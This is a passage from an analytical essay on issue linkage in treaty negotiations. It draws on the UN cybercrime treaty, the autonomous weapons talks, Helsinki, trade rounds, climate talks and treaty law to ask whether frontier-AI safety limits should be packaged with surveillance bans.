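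The talks combined two subjects with different supporters. Some governments mainly wanted foreign help with investigations, and others wanted to prevent that help from being used in the wrong investigations. Under the final treaty, states must help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries, criticising the government carries a sentence of that length. But a state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for reasons such as political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

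If the negotiators failed to reach consensus, they could decide by a two-thirds majority vote. In August 2024 Iran asked them to delete the clause against using the treaty to suppress rights. They refused by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Under a strict consensus rule, Iran could have threatened to block the whole treaty unless the clause was removed. The committee then approved the full text and the General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, both without a vote.

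The safeguards are still weaker than rights groups wanted. The treaty requires checks on police powers, such as independent review and a right to a remedy, but it ties them to each state's domestic law. A government whose courts rarely refuse the police could claim to comply without changing much. The duties to cooperate remained broad, so the compromise weakened the rights provisions more than the crime provisions. We would expect this if the states that disliked the safeguards could bargain over them separately.

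Negotiators also cut the list of offences, removing several proposals that worried free-speech groups. Narrowing that part of the agenda made the treaty better for human rights. "Broader" and "weaker" are therefore poor labels for the whole negotiation. More offences would have increased cooperation between police forces, but also the danger to the people they investigate.

The treaty gained about 70 signatories at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. It is open for signature until 31 December 2026 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

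### The weapons conference in Geneva

The conference held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 had the much narrower task of deciding whether to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. It was a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that are excessively injurious or have indiscriminate effects.

They already had material to work with. A 2023 mandate, reprinted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), required an expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding the instrument's legal nature. The group had agreed on the elements, according to a UN transcript of a preparatory meeting. The elements had become weaker during the drafting. In September 2026 the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check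 targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026).

Campaigners wanted the conference to allow one year for negotiating a binding protocol, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. On 22 October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland proposed a timetable in which an expert group would meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

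The same month, 163 states voted in the General Assembly for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five votes against. Nine states abstained, including China. The vote did not commit any state to a binding treaty, and far fewer governments had endorsed the Irish timetable.

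In Geneva, Russia first objected to the participation of observers, including the EU and civil-society organisations, which prevented the conference from adopting an agenda on its first day. The United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports the conference president as saying that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) identifies Russia as the state that refused the word.

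The delegates announced a compromise on autonomous weapons under which an expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But the parties have not promised that the instrument will be binding. The group will make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should become a protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

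The result fits Underdal's law fairly well, since the parties adopted only what Russia would accept. A reluctant state's opening position is also a poor guide to what it will accept. The United States had asked for five years and optional guidelines, yet agreed to two years and left open the possibility of binding rules.

Reports of other governments' positions conflict. Bot Mutiny lists France and Germany among the states that called for a strict negotiating mandate. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* (2026), which also relays the Guardian's reporting, puts them among the states that argued for a non-binding agreement. The Antena 3 article lists China among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one, although China had abstained in October. The American delegation said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, but it would not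 commit to a binding treaty.

### Consensus, power and breadth as causes

The Geneva talks show that negotiating on a single subject does not guarantee a strong text. But the same delegations might have agreed on even less if they had also been arguing about police surveillance, so the talks do not establish that a broader agenda would have been harmless.

The consensus rule mattered because most governments in Geneva wanted to go further, and a majority vote could have given them a stronger mandate. But consensus does not always produce weak rules. In 1995 the parties to the same convention banned blinding laser weapons, also by consensus. No army depended on those weapons, and the United States had changed its policy shortly before the conference. Major military powers now expect autonomous weapons to be useful and are investing in them, so they have much more reason to use their veto.

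Governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions took the subject out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and agreed on a treaty elsewhere in 2008. They got a strong text, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. The move removed the reluctant states' power over the wording but did not make them more willing to give up the weapons.

The AI convention shows that a powerful state can weaken a text without a formal veto if the other states want its signature badly enough. For a treaty on frontier AI, other states would want the American and Chinese signatures even more.

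There is less evidence about breadth, because only one of the three negotiations, the cybercrime talks, joined subjects that different governments wanted. The treaty's provisions on crime kept most of their force, which is mild evidence against the prediction that one disputed subject will weaken the rest. But no similar UN negotiation left out the safeguards, so nobody can say whether governments would have agreed on stronger cooperation without them or failed to agree on a treaty.

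A fair test would follow a negotiation in which the agenda changed but the governments and the decision rule stayed the same. Researchers could score each catastrophic-risk provision for binding language, exemptions and inspection powers in the last draft before a surveillance ban was added, then score the same provisions in later drafts. If the limit on self-replication lost its inspection powers after the ban was added, and the states that opposed the ban had asked for the change, the sceptics would have good evidence that a broader agenda weakens the rest of the treaty. If only the surveillance ban became weaker, that prediction would look wrong.

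Researchers would also have to find out why negotiators changed the agenda. Negotiators may add a subject because the talks are already failing, or drop one because agreement is close, and either would make broad agendas look worse than narrow ones. Comparing only finished treaties would leave out the talks that collapsed. A simulated negotiation could avoid these problems by randomly assigning groups to a narrow or a broad agenda, although students playing interior ministers would not risk losing a real surveillance system.

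## What past package deals achieved

Governments have often packaged human rights or other disputed terms with something the reluctant side wanted, though they have never traded a surveillance ban for a limit on frontier AI. How the disputed terms fared depended a good deal on whether the reluctant side could get what it wanted without accepting them.

### The Helsinki Final Act

From 1954 the Soviet Union repeatedly asked for a conference on European security, mainly because it wanted other governments to accept the borders established after the Second World War. When the talks opened in the early 1970s, the members of the European Community wanted commitments on human rights and on everyday contact between East and West, such as family reunions and access to foreign newspapers. Thirty-five states, including the United States and Canada, accepted both demands in the Helsinki Final Act of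 August 1975.

The conference worked by consensus, so Western delegations could hold up the parts about borders until they were satisfied with the humanitarian parts. The text also ties the two together by listing the inviolability of frontiers and respect for human rights among ten principles that apply equally. Both sides compromised. Borders could still change by peaceful agreement, which mattered to West Germany, and the principles included non-intervention in internal affairs, which Soviet officials later cited when foreigners complained about political prisoners.

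The Final Act is not a treaty, and Soviet leaders apparently expected to ignore the parts they disliked. Anatoly Dobrynin, their ambassador in Washington, recalled the foreign minister reassuring worried colleagues that they would remain masters in their own house. But the Soviet press printed the full text, and in May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to record violations. Activists in other Soviet republics copied them, and the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 also appealed to the Final Act. Western diplomats could raise individual cases at regular review meetings.

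The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the rights provisions of the Helsinki Final Act helped to end communist rule. On his account, they gave scattered dissidents a common language and a reason to organise, and made it harder for Western governments to treat repression as a purely domestic matter. If he is right, the provisions had a greater effect than the signatories intended, even though the text was weak.

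Thomas has a strong case that the Final Act shaped how dissidents worked, but its contribution to the fall of their governments is much harder to establish. The authorities jailed Orlov in 1977, and by September 1982 they had arrested or exiled so many members of the Moscow group that the few remaining members dissolved it. Poland's Solidarity movement grew out of strikes and had the support of the Catholic Church, and Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to use force in 1989 had economic and personal causes as well. Charter 77 also relied on the two main UN human rights treaties, which had just become part of Czechoslovak law, so its founders would have had something to quote even without Helsinki. Albania's communists, who had refused to take part in the conference, also lost power by 1992.

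The most important feature of Helsinki for an AI agreement is that Moscow opposed the rights provisions but badly wanted border recognition, which the provisions' supporters could refuse. European governments also have one thing that China wants, the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips. But border recognition gave Moscow no new weapon, whereas better chipmaking equipment would help China train more powerful models. Offering it in return for a surveillance ban could therefore increase the catastrophic risk.

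Helsinki also depended on ordinary people being able to observe abuses. A family knew whether it had received an exit visa, but people often do not know that software has tracked them. A government with good surveillance could also find local monitors more easily than the KGB did.

### The Jackson-Vanik amendment

In October 1972 the United States promised the Soviet Union ordinary tariff terms, known as most-favoured-nation status, as part of a trade agreement that also settled Soviet debts from the Second World War. Congress had to approve the tariff terms. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik wanted to withhold them, along with government credits, from communist countries that restricted emigration. They were mainly concerned about Soviet Jews. Moscow had just imposed a heavy exit tax on those with a university education.

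The Jackson-Vanik amendment became law in January 1975 as part of the Trade Act of 1974. Moscow rejected the trade agreement within two weeks. Soviet leaders had given private assurances about emigration, but they considered it humiliating to accept a public condition on how they treated their own citizens. They were also getting less in return, because Congress had separately limited new export credits to $300 million over four years. The credits probably mattered more to them than the tariffs.

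Moscow wanted trade, so the first condition for a bargain was present. But it thought it had already made concessions for the trade terms in 1972, and Congress was now asking for more. Raymond Garthoff, an American diplomat who wrote a history of the period, thought Congress's intervention spoiled Soviet expectations of the benefits President Nixon had promised.

Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated for Nixon, preferred quiet diplomacy and could point to its results. About 400 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1968 and nearly 35,000 in 1973. Jackson's supporters could answer that many of the 35,000 left while his amendment was before Congress, so the threat may have helped. After Moscow rejected the deal, the number fell to about 13,000 in 1975. It then rose to about 51,000 in 1979, dropped below 1,000 in the mid-1980s and passed 70,000 in 1989. The amendment was in force throughout those last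 four changes, so it cannot explain them by itself. They more closely follow the state of relations between the superpowers.

Other communist governments accepted the terms. Romania received the lower tariffs in 1975 and Hungary in 1978, under a procedure that let the president waive the restriction each year in return for assurances on emigration. Both countries were smaller than the Soviet Union and had more to gain from Western trade relative to their economies. Some governments may therefore accept a rights condition even if the most important one refuses it.

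Congress could attach a similar condition to an AI deal. If American and Chinese negotiators agreed on limits for frontier models in return for easier Chinese access to chips, legislators could make the chip licences conditional on an end to surveillance in Xinjiang. China's leaders would probably want the chips at least as much as the Soviet leaders wanted trade. But they too would be accepting a public judgement on how they govern, and could reasonably suspect that Congress would later add another condition.

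### The Law of the Sea Convention

At the UN talks on the law of the sea, held from 1973 to 1982, nearly every group of states had a different priority. Coastal states wanted control of fish and oil up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Naval powers, above all the United States and the Soviet Union, wanted their ships to pass freely through more than a hundred straits that would fall within wider territorial waters. Developing countries wanted a share of the metals on the deep seabed, which a new international authority would manage and partly mine.

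Negotiators put all of this in one convention and forbade reservations except where the text expressly allowed them. A state that wanted the rules on straits therefore had to accept the rules on mining. Haas criticised the package as premature.

When the conference voted in April 1982, 130 states voted in favour, four voted against and 17 abstained. The United States voted against. The Reagan administration objected to the mining rules, which limited production and obliged companies to share technology. It accepted most of the rest, and in March 1983 it announced that it would follow the navigation provisions as customary law, which binds states through general practice whether or not they sign a treaty. It also claimed its own 200-mile zone. The link failed because other states could not easily withhold the parts the United States liked.

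Most of the early ratifications came from developing countries, which lacked the money and technology to mine the seabed. In July 1994, a few months before the convention took effect, governments adopted a second agreement that removed the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's council if it joined. Most industrial countries then became members, but the US Senate has never given its approval.

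The part that an essential state opposed survived for twelve years and then lost most of its force, although the new text kept the authority and the principle that seabed minerals belong to humanity as a whole. Low metal prices made the change easier, since nobody had begun commercial mining and the poorer countries were giving up a distant income. The dispute over mining had kept rich countries out of the convention for over a decade.

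A combined AI treaty would share the main weakness of this package, because limits on catastrophic risk also protect states that do not join. However, the mining rules determined who gets the profits, so they resemble development provisions more than rights bans. A later agreement could replace a technology-sharing duty with money, but it is less clear what could replace a ban on social scoring.

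### World trade talks

The Tokyo Round of trade talks, which ended in 1979, produced ten agreements that governments could choose among, as Davis (2001) describes in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*. Negotiators discussed dairy products, meat and grain in separate groups, and a country could stay out of those agreements whatever it agreed to in other areas. Farm trade barely changed. Europe refused to reform its agricultural policy and Japan kept many of its quotas, as Schoppa notes in *Agricultural Trade*.

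The Uruguay Round (1986 to 1994) was a single undertaking, so each government had to accept the whole result. Rich countries wanted rules on patents, copyright and services. Many developing countries disliked those rules but wanted to export more food and clothing. The United States and other farm exporters wanted Japan and Europe to open their food markets. When talks on farming stalled in Brussels in 1990, Latin American delegations walked out and refused to negotiate on anything else. A year later Arthur Dunkel, the head of the trade organisation, put every subject into one draft.

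The Uruguay Round created the World Trade Organization. Japan ended its ban on rice imports, and Europe agreed to cut its farm subsidies by 20%. Rich countries also promised to remove their quotas on clothing, but put off most of the removals until the end of a ten-year transition. Developing countries accepted the intellectual property rules, with extra time to apply them, and many later felt they had given up too much.

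The United States and the European Community also made it harder for other countries to refuse the package. They withdrew from the original General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade when they joined the World Trade Organization, so a country that rejected the package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. Naval powers never faced such a threat over the Law of the Sea.

After 1994 that threat was gone, since a government that blocked a new deal would keep everything it had won in the old one. The Doha Round, launched in 2001 as another single undertaking, never produced a complete package. The same approach had worked before in the same institution, and it probably failed this time mainly because governments had become comfortable without a new agreement.

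Labour standards are the closest thing to a rights provision in trade talks. In the 1990s the United States and some European governments wanted the WTO to deal with core standards such as freedom to join a union and the abolition of forced and child labour. Most developing countries objected, suspecting that rich countries would use the standards as an excuse to shut out cheap goods. At a meeting in Singapore in 1996, ministers declared their support for the standards, left the work to the International Labour Organization, and rejected using them for protectionism. President Clinton raised the possibility of trade sanctions again in a newspaper interview during the 1999 Seattle meeting. The meeting collapsed, but labour standards were not the only cause. Davis identifies agriculture as one of the main divisions.

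The opponents of labour standards badly wanted access to rich markets, but they already had much of it, and the standards would have given importers a new reason to take it away. To them the proposal looked like a threat with nothing offered in return. Northern campaigners who expect the Global South to welcome rights provisions in an AI treaty should probably take this episode seriously. The AI case is easier for them in one respect, because a ban on social scoring would not endanger a poor country's exports unless that country sells social scoring systems.

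The 1996 meeting also set up working groups on investment, competition, government procurement and customs procedures, which became known as the Singapore issues. The European Union, Japan and South Korea wanted rules on all four, while most developing countries did not. The United States could have accepted some or all of them but cared more about market access. The dispute helped cause the collapse of a ministerial meeting in Cancún in 2003, and the next year members dropped all but customs procedures.

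That surviving issue, customs procedures, led to the Trade Facilitation Agreement of 2013, which governments concluded separately from the rest of the Doha Round. The agreement lets developing countries delay some obligations until they have received the help they need to carry them out. An AI treaty could use the same arrangement for testing laboratories, which would answer the complaint that many of these governments make about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But customs procedures succeeded because faster customs clearance benefits almost every trading country. The other three issues didn't offer such a widely shared benefit, and neither does a surveillance ban.

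### Trade offers in alliance talks

Cases like these are famous partly because something dramatic happened, so they may not represent package deals in general. Poast studied military alliances more systematically. Failed talks usually leave no treaty to count, so he searched diplomatic histories for them and combined them with a database of alliances that states did form. This produced 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 involving at least one European power, of which 181 ended in agreement and 127 did not.

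He chose alliances because governments usually negotiate them separately from trade, so a trade concession offered during alliance talks clearly links two issues that did not need to go together. Only 12 of the 308 negotiations included such an offer, and another eight included an offer of aid. In 1816, for example, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies, and Britain asked Spain to open those colonies to trade, but Spain refused.

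In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) used matching to compare negotiations from 1860 to 1945 that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not. An offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. However, historians may have left out some offers in talks that failed, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. When Poast allowed for such gaps, the effect could be at most 23 points.

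The same method gives the opposite result for 1815 to 1859, when a trade offer reduced the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. The result is statistically significant, but the sample is so small that Poast urges great caution. His explanation is that European governments did not much value trade agreements until Britain and France signed a famous one in 1860. That accounts for an offer having no effect, but a harmful effect also requires suspicion, and there was plenty of suspicion at the time. In the 1840s, the British free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden thought it better not to press foreigners to adopt free trade, because they distrusted England's motives.

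Poast's results after 1860 support adding development provisions to an AI treaty, provided that the recipients value what the treaty offers and do not suspect the giver. They provide very little evidence about adding something that an essential state dislikes. Poast argues that if linkage works for alliances, where a state's survival may be at stake, it should work for easier subjects too. This argument does not extend to rights provisions such as a surveillance ban, because they demand more of the reluctant state, whereas a trade offer gives it a benefit.

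### Farm products and industrial exports

In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) studied a harder case, in which linkage had to persuade governments to do something that powerful domestic groups opposed. Japanese and European farmers had long resisted imports. Davis found that formally linking agricultural and industrial issues encouraged both Japan and Europe to open their markets in negotiations with the United States between 1970 and 1999.

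Her earlier working paper gives the details for Japan. She treated talks on each product as a separate case, recorded whether they led to no, minor or major liberalisation, and scored how strongly they were linked to other sectors from 0 to 3. A stand-alone negotiation on beef and oranges scored 0 and the Uruguay Round scored 3. She used a statistical model for ranked outcomes to estimate how each factor changed the chance of major liberalisation with the others held constant.

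| Change in the negotiation (153 US–Japan cases) | Change in probability of major liberalisation (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| From no link with other sectors to the strongest link | +70 |
| Adding a ruling that Japan had broken trade rules | +66 |
| From no threat to the strongest American threat | +38 |

The margin of error on the first figure is 11 points either way. Davis attributes the effect to domestic lobbying. Japanese manufacturers wanted the industrial parts of the Uruguay Round, and once they believed there could be no deal without farming, they pressed their government to compromise on it. Japan's export association endorsed Dunkel's draft as a whole. By contrast, when Asia-Pacific governments discussed trade in 1998 under rules that let each country set its own pace, business stayed mostly silent and Japan refused to make any concessions on fish.

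Seventy points is a very large effect, and I don't expect it to carry over to other negotiations. The Uruguay Round supplied about 21 of the Japanese cases and much of the evidence for strong linkage. Those cases had the same chairman, deadline and world economy, so in some respects they are closer to one observation than to 21. Anything else unusual about that round would be counted in the estimate as an effect of linkage.

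The explanation is still useful for AI. It predicts that a government will accept a disputed provision if a strong domestic group wants the rest of the package and believes the parts cannot be separated. American technology companies might be such a group if a treaty gave them access to foreign markets. Chinese companies would like better chips, but they have much less freedom to lobby against the police and security ministries than Japanese manufacturers had to lobby against farmers. AI diplomacy also has nothing like the trade rulings that made it easier for Japanese politicians to give way.

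### Climate talks

Governments in climate negotiations often disagree about what should be on the agenda. McKibben (2014), in *To Link or Not to Link?*, used recordings of the UN conferences in Bali in 2007 and Copenhagen in 2009 to study when governments try to add or remove issues. In Copenhagen, for instance, Sierra Leone proposed adding forest law enforcement, and Brazil wanted to leave carbon capture and storage for a later conference.

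States tried to add an issue in about 21% of McKibben's observations and to remove one in about 11%. Some agendas offered more room for trades because states valued the issues differently. McKibben reports in the *Web Appendix for "To Link or Not to Link?"* that on these agendas, states that stood to lose a lot if the talks failed became less likely to add issues. She measured this potential loss by combining a country's exposure to climate change with its poverty. High emitters, which would pay most if the talks succeeded, became more likely to try to remove issues.

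This makes sense if each side was considering what it would have to give up in a deal. A vulnerable country has no reason to complicate an agenda that already looks promising, while a large polluter may want to remove whatever makes a burdensome agreement possible. The measures are rough because McKibben assigned positions mainly by whether a country belonged to the industrialised group under the Kyoto Protocol. Her study explains who changes an agenda, but not whether the change produces a better agreement.

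Jepsen (2011) addressed that second question in *Fra konflikt til kompromis*. He judged how likely a separate agreement on each of five subjects in the climate talks would have been, based on the interests involved. He then compared those judgements with what governments agreed in Cancún in 2010.

The exchange he describes works like the earlier one between the port and the river. In his illustrative numbers, rich countries gain 8 from slower deforestation and developing countries lose 2. When rich countries give money to help poor countries adapt to a warmer climate, the rich countries lose 4 and the recipients gain 4.

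Jepsen concluded that linkage had helped governments agree on forests, technology, adaptation and finance, including a promise of $100 billion a year from 2020. Parts of the text explicitly make developing countries' action on forests and emissions depend on support. He found no such wording on adaptation and relied instead on participants' accounts and leaked American cables. He also had to estimate how separate negotiations would have gone, and if that estimate was too pessimistic, he gave linkage too much credit.

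Linkage did little to advance the central issue, emissions cuts. Avoiding deep cuts was a high priority for both the United States and China, so neither could easily win the other's consent by offering something in return. The American delegation had also said that China should not expect any of the money. Jepsen contrasts this with the ozone talks of the 1980s, in which developing countries wanted financial help more than they wanted to avoid obligations, so richer countries could pay them to join.

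The stalemate also set back talks on the other subjects. Before Copenhagen, some developing countries had refused to settle the forest deal unless rich countries promised emission cuts. The conference then broke down without adopting a fairly advanced text on forests. The Mexican chair made progress in Cancún a year later by keeping the argument over binding cuts separate from the other negotiations.

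This is probably the closest parallel to a combined AI treaty, because it involves the same two essential states and both dislike a central part of the deal. If the United States and China each resist some of the rights provisions, a development fund for other countries will not change their minds. Jepsen recommends linking emission cuts only to something that one of the two wants more than it wants to avoid the cuts, which he thinks would be hard to find. Nobody has yet identified such an incentive for accepting a surveillance ban.

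Jepsen's later doctoral thesis, *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed* (2013), covers a longer period. It tests the optimistic view that linkage makes package deals possible against the pessimistic view that it encourages governments to hide information, keep reopening issues and hold the talks hostage. Jepsen examined 25 linkages in the negotiations that led to the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Copenhagen Accord. He traced how each linkage developed and compared which combinations of conditions came before success, a method that does not produce a single figure for the effect.

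Both views were partly right. Linkage allowed package deals only where the parties could gain from a trade, someone provided leadership, and the process had legitimacy. Even then, it made the talks take more time and effort than they needed to. Legitimacy was a problem at Copenhagen, where a small group of leaders wrote the final text and several excluded governments refused to adopt it. An AI draft written by Washington and Beijing could provoke the same reaction, although the excluded governments would matter less for limits on frontier models.

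### Why negotiators linked the issues

All these studies must account for the fact that negotiators choose when to link issues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 negotiations are easy and reach agreement 80% of the time, that 50 are hard and reach it 20% of the time, and that linkage doesn't change either rate. If governments link issues in 40 of the easy talks and 10 of the hard ones, 68% of the linked talks will succeed, compared with 32% of the others. A researcher who could not tell easy talks from hard ones would conclude that linkage doubles the chance of agreement.

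If governments instead save linkage for talks that are already failing, the two percentages are reversed and linkage looks harmful. Both habits are plausible. The political scientist James Morrow has pointed out that the other side can read an offer to link issues as a sign of weakness.

Matching corrects for this problem only as far as researchers can measure what made the talks easy or hard. For the alliances before 1860, Poast matched on features such as the size of the smallest army, shared borders and whether a crisis was under way, but he could not match on whether the diplomats privately expected to succeed. Davis's study is partly protected from the problem because governments fixed the agenda of the Uruguay Round years before they settled most individual products. But they had agreed to include farming in a single undertaking partly because they already thought some reform was possible.

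The results on climate talks suggest a further distortion. If the states that would bear the burden of an agreement remove issues when the agenda starts to look promising, narrow agendas will tend to precede weak agreements, even if the narrowness itself doesn't weaken them. For the same reason, an American or Chinese request to drop the rights provisions from an AI treaty would be hard to interpret. Those provisions could be blocking the limits on frontier AI, or the whole package could be closer to passing than that government wants.

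## Whether linked provisions are kept after signature

A government that accepted a surveillance ban to get a limit on frontier AI has a reason to break the ban once the limit is in force. No world authority can make it comply, so the other members have to make sure it would lose more than it gained by cheating. Besides helping them reach agreement, linkage can help them do this, because they can respond to a breach of one provision by suspending another.

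### Using one provision to enforce another

Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, models two governments that face the same issues year after year. Each issue is a prisoner's dilemma. A government that cheats gains once, then loses the benefits of cooperation because the other side stops cooperating. If the expected loss is larger than the gain, the difference is "slack enforcing power". When issues are separable, meaning the outcome on one does not change the value of the other, governments can link them and use the slack on one to deter cheating on the other.

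In an invented example, a government values each year's benefit at two-thirds of the same benefit a year earlier, so a steady benefit in all future years is worth twice one year's benefit. The catastrophic-risk limit is worth 3 a year to this government, and breaking it would bring a one-time gain of 4. The rights ban is worth 2 a year, and breaking it would bring a one-time gain of 5.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Value of future cooperation | Does it hold? |
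|---|---:|---:|---|
| Limit alone | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Rights ban alone | 5 | 4 | No |
| Both, linked | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| Both, linked, if the gain on rights rises to 7 | 11 | 10 | No |

The linked rows add the two gains from cheating because a government that will lose everything for any breach might as well cheat on everything. At first, the loss exceeds the gain by 2 on the limit and falls short of it by only 1 on the ban, so the package holds. When the gain from breaking the rights ban rises to 7, the loss falls short by 3 on the ban. The government then breaks both provisions, including the limit, which it would have kept if the two had been separate.

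Spagnolo accepts that a badly designed link can reduce cooperation, but argues that governments free to choose would avoid such links. That is reasonable if they know all the gains and losses, as his model assumes. In practice, the gain from surveillance could rise after signature, for instance if protests threaten a government that had expected stability.

Linking also changes how patient a government has to be to keep its commitments. With the original gains, a government will keep the limit alone if it values next year's benefits at 57% or more of this year's. The threshold is 71% for the rights ban alone and 64% for the linked package, so linking makes the ban easier to keep and the limit harder to keep. A government at 60%, perhaps because it expects to lose power soon, would keep a separate limit but break the package.

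*Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão 2002) finds a similar trade-off when governments can choose how strict each policy is. If two policies are independent and one is easier to enforce, linking them strengthens one and weakens the other. In the example, the governments could make the failed package hold by loosening the safety limit until breaking it gained only 2 and keeping it was worth 2.5 a year. A government that cheated would then gain 9 and lose 9, so both provisions would hold, but the world would be less safe.

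The result is different when the issues affect each other. Spagnolo calls them substitutes if a gain on one matters less to a government that is already gaining on the other. Cheating on both then brings less than the two separate gains added together, and losing both hurts more than the two separate losses, so linking strengthens enforcement. If the issues are complements, a gain on one matters more to a government that is already gaining on the other, and linking weakens enforcement. Surveillance and frontier AI might be complements, since a more powerful model makes a network of cameras more useful to the police.

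*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, an earlier version of the argument, treated linking complements as harmful. The 2001 paper narrows this claim, because a government can cheat on two complements at once whether or not a treaty links them. Linking does harm only if it stops governments from handing the issues to separate, independent agencies that would not coordinate their cheating. An independent safety institute and an independent privacy regulator might be such agencies in some democracies, but that is hard to imagine in a state whose leaders control both.

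People do not always use linkage as the theory predicts. In *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024), each participant played two repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either both with the same partner or each with a different one. Playing both games with one partner did not increase cooperation overall. It made cooperating in both games and defecting in both more common, and cooperating in only one less common. Laboratory players are a poor substitute for governments, but this pattern should worry supporters of a package, because it suggests that a dispute over one subject could spread to the other.

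### Why repression is not a prisoner's dilemma

The example assumed that the rights ban is worth 2 a year to a government that obeys it. In a prisoner's dilemma, that value comes from the other side's restraint. If China and the United States both limit self-replicating AI, each is safer because of the other's limits. But if one country's police track its citizens, the other country's government loses little. That government could retaliate by tracking its own citizens, but this would harm them and not the government that broke the ban.

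Hafner-Burton (2005) writes in *Trading Human Rights* that trade agreements deal with harm that crosses borders, while human rights agreements regulate how governments treat individuals, and that most human rights agreements have no means of enforcement beyond persuasion.

Linkage is much harder to sustain if the ban brings the government no benefit. Suppose obeying the ban leaves the government worse off by 1 a year. Breaking it avoids that loss now and in every later year, which is worth 3 altogether. Adding the gain of 4 from breaking the limit makes 7, more than the 6 that the government would lose, so the linked package fails. The limit could support the ban only if obeying the ban left the government worse off by two-thirds of a point a year or less. Even a mildly unwelcome provision could therefore give a government reason to break the whole package.

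Some rights rules are more reciprocal. Each side in a war may hold the other's soldiers, so each has a reason to treat prisoners decently. A ban on spying on one another's citizens, or on hunting dissidents abroad, would also give governments a reason to comply, since a government that broke it could lose its protection. But such a ban would not cover people under surveillance by their own government, whom the campaign for a ban most wants to protect.

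Other governments may still care about those people, as C does in the earlier four-party example. C cannot threaten to violate rights itself, so it has to threaten something else. *Linkage Politics* describes this possibility in theory, with a breach in a domestic relationship causing international cooperation to break down. Citizens who consider the treaty legitimate might add pressure, but C's threat works only if C has something to withdraw and would withdraw it.

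### When a breach allows suspension

Governments also need legal grounds to suspend one treaty duty because another state has broken a different one. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980) has default rules for this. China is a party to the convention, and the United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 44, a state that uses a treaty's withdrawal clause must normally leave the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. A government that no longer wanted the surveillance ban therefore could not drop it and keep the rest of the agreement.

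A state might instead rely on one of the convention's general grounds for ending a treaty, such as a fundamental change of circumstances. If the ground concerns only certain clauses, the state can end those clauses alone, but only if they are separable in their application, the other parties' consent to the treaty did not depend on them, and continuing with the rest would not be unjust. A package deal could easily fail the consent condition. If C accepted the rest of the treaty only to get a surveillance ban, the ban was an essential basis of C's consent.

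Under Article 60, a state commits a material breach if it repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a combined treaty, the surveillance ban would probably count as essential. If the treaty had only two parties, a material breach by one would let the other suspend or end all or part of it, so the United States could suspend a safety limit if China violated the surveillance ban.

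In a treaty with many parties, the other members can do this if they all agree. A member acting alone can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender if the breach specially affects it. It can suspend its own duties more generally only if the treaty is one where a party's breach "radically changes the position of every party". Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, because a state that disarms while another secretly rearms is in danger. A limit on frontier AI fits this description well, but a limit on a state's surveillance of its own citizens does not, and a breach of that limit may not specially affect any other member.

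By default, a single government would struggle to justify leaving the safety limits on the grounds that another had broken the surveillance ban. But the rule depends on the character of the treaty, which lawyers could easily dispute if the treaty were half arms control and half human rights. A government that already wanted to escape the limits could use a rights breach as its excuse.

Article 60 also bars states from using these rules to suspend provisions that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character. If this exception covered the surveillance ban, members could not respond to a breach of the safety limits by spying on their own people. The exception would not clearly protect the safety limits in a dispute over rights, though a lawyer could argue that a rule against mass casualties also protects people.

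Under Article 43, a state that leaves a treaty keeps any duties it has independently of that treaty. A member of the main UN treaty on civil and political rights would still have to respect privacy after leaving an AI agreement. No comparable general treaty covers self-replicating AI, so the collapse of a combined agreement would leave a larger legal gap on catastrophic risk than on human rights.

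### Keeping a rights dispute away from the safety limits

Drafters can replace most of these defaults, because a treaty's own rules on breach take precedence over Article 60. They could put the rights and safety provisions in separate parts and state that a breach of the rights part never justifies suspending the safety part. They could also declare that no state's consent to one part depended on the other. A member that broke the surveillance ban might then face a public finding or lose its vote on the governing body or its access to a development fund, while all members' duties on frontier models continued.

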